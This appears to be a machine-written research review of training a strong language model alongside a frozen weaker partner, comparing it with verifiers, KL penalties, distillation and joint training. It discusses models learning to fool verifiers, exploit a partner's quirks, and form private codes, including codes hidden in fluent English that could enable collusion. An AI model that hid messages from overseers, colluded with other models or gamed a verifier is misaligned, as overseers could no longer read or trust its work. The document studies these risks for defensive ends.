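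### What people can do once the model has gone

In the tests with cooks, builders and writers, the agent stayed until the task was over, so a good result may mean only that it did much of the work. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, had 118 participants work out a strategy for a problem with a language model, then carry out the solution without the model. This tests whether the person can use what the model explained.

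The models had no special training for working with people. Those with better benchmark scores tended to produce better results with people, but the relationship was inconsistent and had clear exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers would have to optimise specifically for knowledge transfer. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of reasoning traces also suggests this, since a strong model's accuracy poorly predicted how well weaker models could continue its work.

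The form of an AI's help affects what people learn from it. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, 288 participants predicted house prices with advice from machine learning models. Models that showed their decision rules, especially simple ones, improved the predictions people later made without help. Opaque or more complicated models helped people judge how much weight to give the advice. An assistant could therefore become easier to work with while teaching its user very little.

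Neither CollabLLM nor AssistanceZero rewards the assistant for what the user can do afterwards. A developer could add such a reward by ending the conversation early and having the simulated user finish the task alone. But a capable language model playing a beginner may already be able to finish the task, and would then succeed even if the assistant's explanation was poor. The simulated user would need to actually lack the knowledge, as a small frozen junior model does, and learn from an explanation as a person would.

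## How training with a frozen weak partner differs from the alternatives

In tandem training, a strong model (the senior) works on a task with one particular frozen weak model (the junior), and which of them writes next is chosen at random. The senior is rewarded when they finish the task correctly. Other methods also use a weak model to train a strong one, or try to make a strong model's work clearer. Given the same two models and problems, all these methods can favour different solutions.

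### What the objective rewards

Write s for the senior, j for the frozen junior, y for a solution they write together and r(y) for its reward of 1 or 0. Training looks for the senior that maximises

V(s) = E[ r(y) | s, j ]

where the average E covers the problems, the coin flips and the words each model happens to choose. Game theorists call a senior that maximises V a best response to j. Because V is an average over coin flips, a solution that would break down after a handoff at one particular point loses little if handoffs rarely fall there.

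Suppose a senior knows two methods for some type of problem. An opaque method succeeds 90% of the time when the senior works alone, but only 30% of the time if the junior takes over partway. A plain method succeeds 85% of the time alone and 75% after a handoff. If a handoff happens with probability h, the success rates in per cent are

opaque: 90 − 60h

plain: 85 − 10h

Solo training, where the handoff probability h is 0, favours the opaque method. With a handoff half the time, the rates are 60% for the opaque method and 80% for the plain one, so training favours the plain one. The rates are equal when 50h = 5, so training favours the plain method once the handoff probability exceeds 10%.

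Handoffs also change the strength of the training signal. Let q be the probability that the senior picks the opaque method, and suppose training adjusts the log-odds of q. The gradient of the success rate is then q(1 − q) times the difference between the two methods' success rates. If q is 1/2, solo training pushes towards the opaque method with a gradient of 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Training with a handoff half the time pushes towards the plain method with a gradient of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, which is four times as strong.

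The example has at most one handoff, after which the senior never returns. In the language experiments, word-level coin flips decide who writes, so the junior writes part of practically every solution, but the senior soon regains control and can repair mistakes. In both cases, the handoff schedule determines how much solo ability training gives up for compatibility, and that schedule may not match how people later use the model. If a weaker partner takes over in only 5% of cases, the opaque method succeeds 87% of the time and the plain one 84.5%, so training with frequent handoffs would have picked the plain method even though it succeeds less often.

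### How other methods would treat the same choice

Training on weak labels makes the junior's answers the target. If the junior uses the plain method and gets 60% of the problems right, a student that copied it perfectly would also use the plain method, but would get 60% right instead of 85%. In practice, students copy only some of the errors. In tandem training, a junior's mistake tends to make the rollout fail, which lowers the reward, so the reward doesn't encourage the senior to imitate the mistake. A major advantage of weak labels is that they don't require correct answers. Tandem training has so far relied on a program that has the correct answer, so it can't yet replace weak labels on tasks that nobody can grade.

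A learned verifier scores the finished solution, so success rates after a handoff don't affect the score. Suppose it gives every opaque solution 0.9, right or wrong, because it can't detect faults in them. It gives plain solutions 0.95 when they are right and 0.2 when they are wrong. If 85% of plain solutions are right, their average score is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.2, or about 0.84, so training on these scores would favour the opaque method. Training would favour the plain method if the verifier gave low scores to anything it couldn't follow.

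A strong model can also learn to fool a fixed verifier. It gains nothing by persuading a weak partner, because the partner has to continue the text and a program then checks the answer. A verifier is still the better choice when the weaker party will only read finished work, because an opaque method does no harm if the answer is easy to check.

A KL penalty compares the senior's token probabilities with the junior's on solutions that the senior writes alone. Treat the choice of method as a single token, and suppose the junior would pick the opaque method 20% of the time. Setting the derivative of the reward minus the penalty to zero shows where training would settle:

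q/(1 − q) = (0.2/0.8) · e^((0.90 − 0.85)/β)

The senior would pick the opaque method 29% of the time with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, 47% with β = 0.04 and practically always with β = 0.001. The formula depends on how often the junior uses each method and on the senior's solo success rates, but not on the success rates after a handoff. If the junior started with the opaque method 80% of the time, perhaps because it had often seen its opening lines in textbooks, a strong penalty would keep the senior on a method that the junior can't finish.

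The penalty can also discourage text that would help. For example, if the junior had never seen the trick of writing the numbers again in reverse order, the penalty for using it would be high, even though the junior could easily continue from there. The underlying difference, according to Jiao and colleagues, is that with a KL penalty the senior never receives a task reward for a solution that the junior helped to write. In their experiments, neither of the two KL coefficients they tried matched tandem training's team score.

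The two signals may also act on different parts of a solution. Jiao and colleagues sampled reasoning steps from solutions to 211 competition problems. A language model, shown one step at a time, sorted them into steps that made sense in isolation and steps that depended on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works". At the start of the context-dependent steps, the junior's cross-entropy was about 0.07 lower on the tandem senior's text than on the GRPO senior's. On self-contained steps, there was almost no difference. A cruder sorting rule based on opening words and final colons gave nearly the same result, although it agreed with the language model on only 73.5% of steps. This suggests that tandem training mainly affects steps that require the reader to have followed the argument. A senior trained with a KL penalty might show the same pattern, but the comparison didn't include one.

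Distillation would change the junior and leave the senior's method alone. A junior trained on the senior's opaque solutions might succeed after a handoff 70% of the time instead of 30%. This can be a sensible way to build a two-model system if one company controls both models. It doesn't help a partner that the developer can't retrain, and a small model may lack the capacity to learn the method.

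A developer could also ask for clarity directly, through a prompt, worked examples or a reward for clear writing. West and colleagues expect such approaches to be brittle and easy to game because they depend on somebody's definition of clarity. A prompt that asks for short sentences and defined symbols might produce a neatly written solution that the junior still can't continue. But if the developer already knows that the junior can't handle generating functions, ruling them out in a prompt takes much less work than tandem training. Jiao and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, with written specifications suited to cases where the desired behaviour is known.

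Finally, the developer could keep the shared rollouts but train both models. The junior might then learn to continue the senior's opaque method, and the pair would succeed without the senior's work becoming clearer to anyone else. The table compares all of these methods.

| Method | Model updated | Where the weak model enters | What counts as success | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | Strong | Supplies the labels | Matching the labels | The student copies the teacher's errors |
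| Learned verifier | Strong, and often the verifier between rounds | Scores finished work | A high score, often combined with a correct answer | Wrong solutions look convincing |
| KL penalty | Strong | Supplies reference probabilities | A correct solo answer in familiar wording | Familiar wording leads to a step the junior can't continue |
| Distillation | Weak | Learns from the strong model's outputs | Matching those outputs | The weak model picks up the style but not the ability |
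| Prompts or worked examples | None, or the strong model | Usually nowhere | Fitting a description of clear work | The work fits the description but stays hard to follow |
| Joint training | Both | Writes part of each solution | A correct joint answer | The pair develops a private code |
| Frozen partner | Strong | Writes part of each solution | A correct joint answer | The senior gives the answer away, prolongs its turns or exploits the junior's quirks |

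### Private conventions

The clearest evidence of private codes comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by building a stack for each of five colours, playing the cards in order, and three misplayed cards end the game. A player can use up a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. A hint can also carry a second meaning that the players have agreed on, such as "discard your oldest card".

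In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents separately by self-play. Each agent averaged 23.97 points with the partner it had trained with. When they paired agents from different training runs, the average fell to 2.52. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

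"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination uses a simple game to explain the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they win 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine, because 1 is more than 0.9. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from one another, so two players from different pairs will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the 0.9-point lever, which is the only one they can both identify.

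Other-Play leads agents to this kind of choice by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable in a game. In Hanabi, swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so the program shuffles them separately for each player in every training game. A code such as "blue means discard your first card" then stops working, because the partner may see the blue hint as red. Formally, training maximises

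E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, φ is a random relabelling and J is the average score.

| Training | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task, predicting whether a card was playable, helped even without Other-Play, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on the information a hint gives about the cards. None of the additions noticeably changed the score with the training partner, so that score can't be used to detect a private code. Other-Play also doesn't prevent every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt this code because every colour has the same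 meaning.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to its score with people.

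Other-Play would be hard to apply to written reasoning because it requires a list of the task's symmetries. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding these is computationally hard. A program could swap the variable names in a proof without changing what the proof means, but it couldn't do the same with most words.

Language models can have incompatible conventions even if they never trained together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they haven't agreed what the light means, a guess based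 on it scores zero on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, chose "on" to mean a cat, although it had noted in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. GPT-5.2, as Bob, concluded that "on" naturally meant a dog. More capable models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

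When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same general written principles for coordinating with unfamiliar partners, the agents consistently removed the wall. West and colleagues distrust this kind of written guidance. These principles are easier to write than a definition of clear reasoning because the game isolates a single, known problem, but they don't make a solution easier for a weaker model to continue.

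### What freezing prevents and what it leaves open

Freezing the junior stops it from learning a code during training. If the senior invents an abbreviation, the junior can use it only if it already knows the meaning or can work it out from the text. Freezing also keeps the junior's behavior constant while the senior adapts to it. If both models change at once, the senior may adapt to habits that the junior then drops, and a higher joint score doesn't show which model improved.

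Researchers met this problem well before tandem training. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained models to negotiate over books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The models first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human dialogues. One model was then trained with reinforcement learning by negotiating with the other. When the researchers updated both models, their language drifted away from human language, so the researchers froze the partner.

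The same experiment shows the main risk of freezing. Training raised the agent's average score against the frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its average score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%, and the agent scored no points without a deal. The frozen partner was too willing to compromise, so the agent had probably learned to hold out for terms that people refused. Negotiation is partly competitive, which gives an agent more reason to exploit its partner than a shared maths problem does. But a cooperative senior can also come to depend on one partner's habits. The chess seniors built for Maia lost their advantage when paired with a weakened Stockfish instead.

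A frozen partner can also make the senior too accommodating. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that an agent trained only with partners that stick to one convention learns to follow the partner's convention, even if the partner could have switched to a better one. West and colleagues' language experiments fit this description, because the senior gave up English to match its junior even though English had worked better. If the junior could have learned to switch, the pair might have stayed with English and solved more problems.

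A model with frozen parameters can still adapt within a conversation. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of language models understood each other poorly at first but agreed on consistent ways of referring to things over later rounds, while pairs of a person and a model did not. A senior could therefore learn to introduce the same shorthand at the start of every rollout, and a frozen junior might pick it up each time. This would be less worrying than a code stored in both models' parameters, because each solution would have to establish the shorthand again, where a reader could see it. But the result with mixed pairs suggests a person might not pick it up as easily.

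People learn a model's shorthand when the model has been trained to develop one. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained a model to describe images so that a listener could pick them out, and rewarded it for both success and brevity. Over repeated games with abstract shapes, its messages became 29% shorter while success rose by 27%. By the fourth time an image appeared, people responded 35% faster to its descriptions of shapes and 52% faster to those of a version trained on another image set. Training with a junior that starts every rollout afresh doesn't reward the senior for developing such a shorthand over repeated encounters, though the shorthand could save a regular human partner a lot of time.

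There is also a more basic objection, which is that training with a fixed partner may discourage collaboration. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, analyse a game in which an agent can either contribute a partial idea or answer independently. Contributing earns less at first, R_col instead of R_ind, but the agents earn a larger reward, R_syn, once they have contributed enough between them. If a fixed partner contributes with probability p, the agent's best strategy is to contribute only when

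p · (R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col

With rewards of 1 for R_syn, 0.7 for R_ind and 0.5 for R_col, the partner would have to contribute at least two-thirds of the time. In longer simulated games, agents trained with fixed partners that contributed 50–70% of the time tended not to contribute, while agents that trained together contributed much more. Park and colleagues also report that joint training improved collaboration between language models.

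This argument applies only partly to tandem training. In Park and colleagues' game, an agent can choose to work independently. In tandem training, a coin flip determines when the junior takes control, regardless of the senior's choices, and both models share one reward. The senior may still learn to avoid depending on the junior, for example by giving the answer early or prolonging its turns, and this incentive is stronger when the junior is weaker.

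*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) reports another result against freezing. Its method trains a strong model on a mixture of that model's own raw token scores and a weaker model's. The strong model scored 68.8% on MATH500 when the weak model trained too, and 63.2% when the weak model stayed frozen. On the easier GSM8K problems, the final scores were almost equal. The strong model was tested alone, so these scores don't show which version would work better with a weak partner. The weak model could also lose some of its mathematical ability when it trained, which would be a serious drawback in a stand-in for a person with a particular level of skill.

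Joint training suits a team that will stay together. However, *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) notes that agents meeting on a network often belong to different owners, so they need to cooperate with partners they never trained with. The same applies to models working with human overseers. Freezing one junior prevents training from changing it to suit the senior, though this doesn't guarantee that the senior will work well with unfamiliar partners.

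### Pools of juniors, alternating updates and anchoring

The most common proposal for avoiding dependence on one junior is to use several. Training then maximises the average score over a pool, and the result depends on who is in it. Suppose a second junior knows the opaque method well. After a handoff, it succeeds 80% of the time with the opaque method and 40% with the plain one. With a handoff half the time, the success rates are:

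| Method | First junior | Second junior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 60% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Plain | 80% | 62.5% | 71.25% |

Training on the average would now narrowly favour the opaque method, which is the worse choice for the first junior. A developer who cared most about the worst-served partner would compare the lower score in each row and choose the plain method. A senior that could identify each junior from its writing might learn to use a different method with each and average 82.5%. But recognising a partner takes time, and Sriraman and colleagues note that an agent trained for a pool may do worse with any one member than an agent trained for that member alone.

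West and colleagues suggest choosing the juniors adaptively, using those that expose failures more often and retiring those the senior has mastered. Neither they nor Jiao and colleagues have tested a pool of juniors with language models. The tests so far come from games, including Overcooked, where varied partners had already helped. *PopGen* (2026) uses a language model to invent partners with different styles of play, and reports better cooperation with new partners than other pool-based methods in four environments. However, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that more varied partners often fail to make an agent reliable with new ones. They instead block off parts of the game during training, exposing the agent to a wider range of poor play.

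Sriraman and colleagues tried to make agents less inclined to follow by adding training partners that could adapt to some conventions but not others. The agent has to find out what each partner can do and steer it towards the best convention they share. According to an earlier version of *ConventionPlay* (2026), the trained agents matched those from existing methods when paired with inflexible partners and did better when paired with adaptable ones. A comparable pool for tandem training might include some juniors that can follow an explained shorthand and some that can't.

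Alternating updates are a compromise between freezing and joint training. One model trains while the other stays frozen, then they swap. *EviDARL* (2026) does this with two agents that answer questions about tables, one collecting evidence and the other reasoning from it. Updating both at once made training unstable, because each agent's objective shifted whenever the other changed. Alternating keeps the objective fixed within each stage, but over many stages the two agents could still develop a format that only they understand, because the evidence agent's reward depends partly on how useful its evidence is to this particular reasoning agent.

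*IB-RL* (2026), a method for training two dialogue agents, also makes each agent practise with saved earlier versions of the other. This should discourage codes that the earlier versions can't follow. In tandem training, a developer could similarly let the junior learn while keeping its original version in the pool of partners. The senior would then get some practice with an improving partner, but would lose reward whenever its writing became unusable to the original junior.

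Anchoring ties the models to ordinary language while they train together. Lewis and colleagues used a form of it as well as freezing the partner. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they trained the agent once more to imitate human dialogues. West and colleagues recommend such constraints, along with verifiers and audits, especially if both models learn. They warn that models trained to continue each other's work could also become better at colluding.

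Models can share a private code even when their wording is ordinary. The Hanabi agents gave only legal hints, but those hints had a special meaning to a particular partner. Two models could likewise write fluent English in which "clearly" signals that the next step is a guess. A KL penalty or further imitation of human text might not prevent this, because the word would still appear in plausible places. Replacing one of the models with a partner that wasn't involved in the training would be a better test, since a code that only the original pair understood should lower the new team's score.
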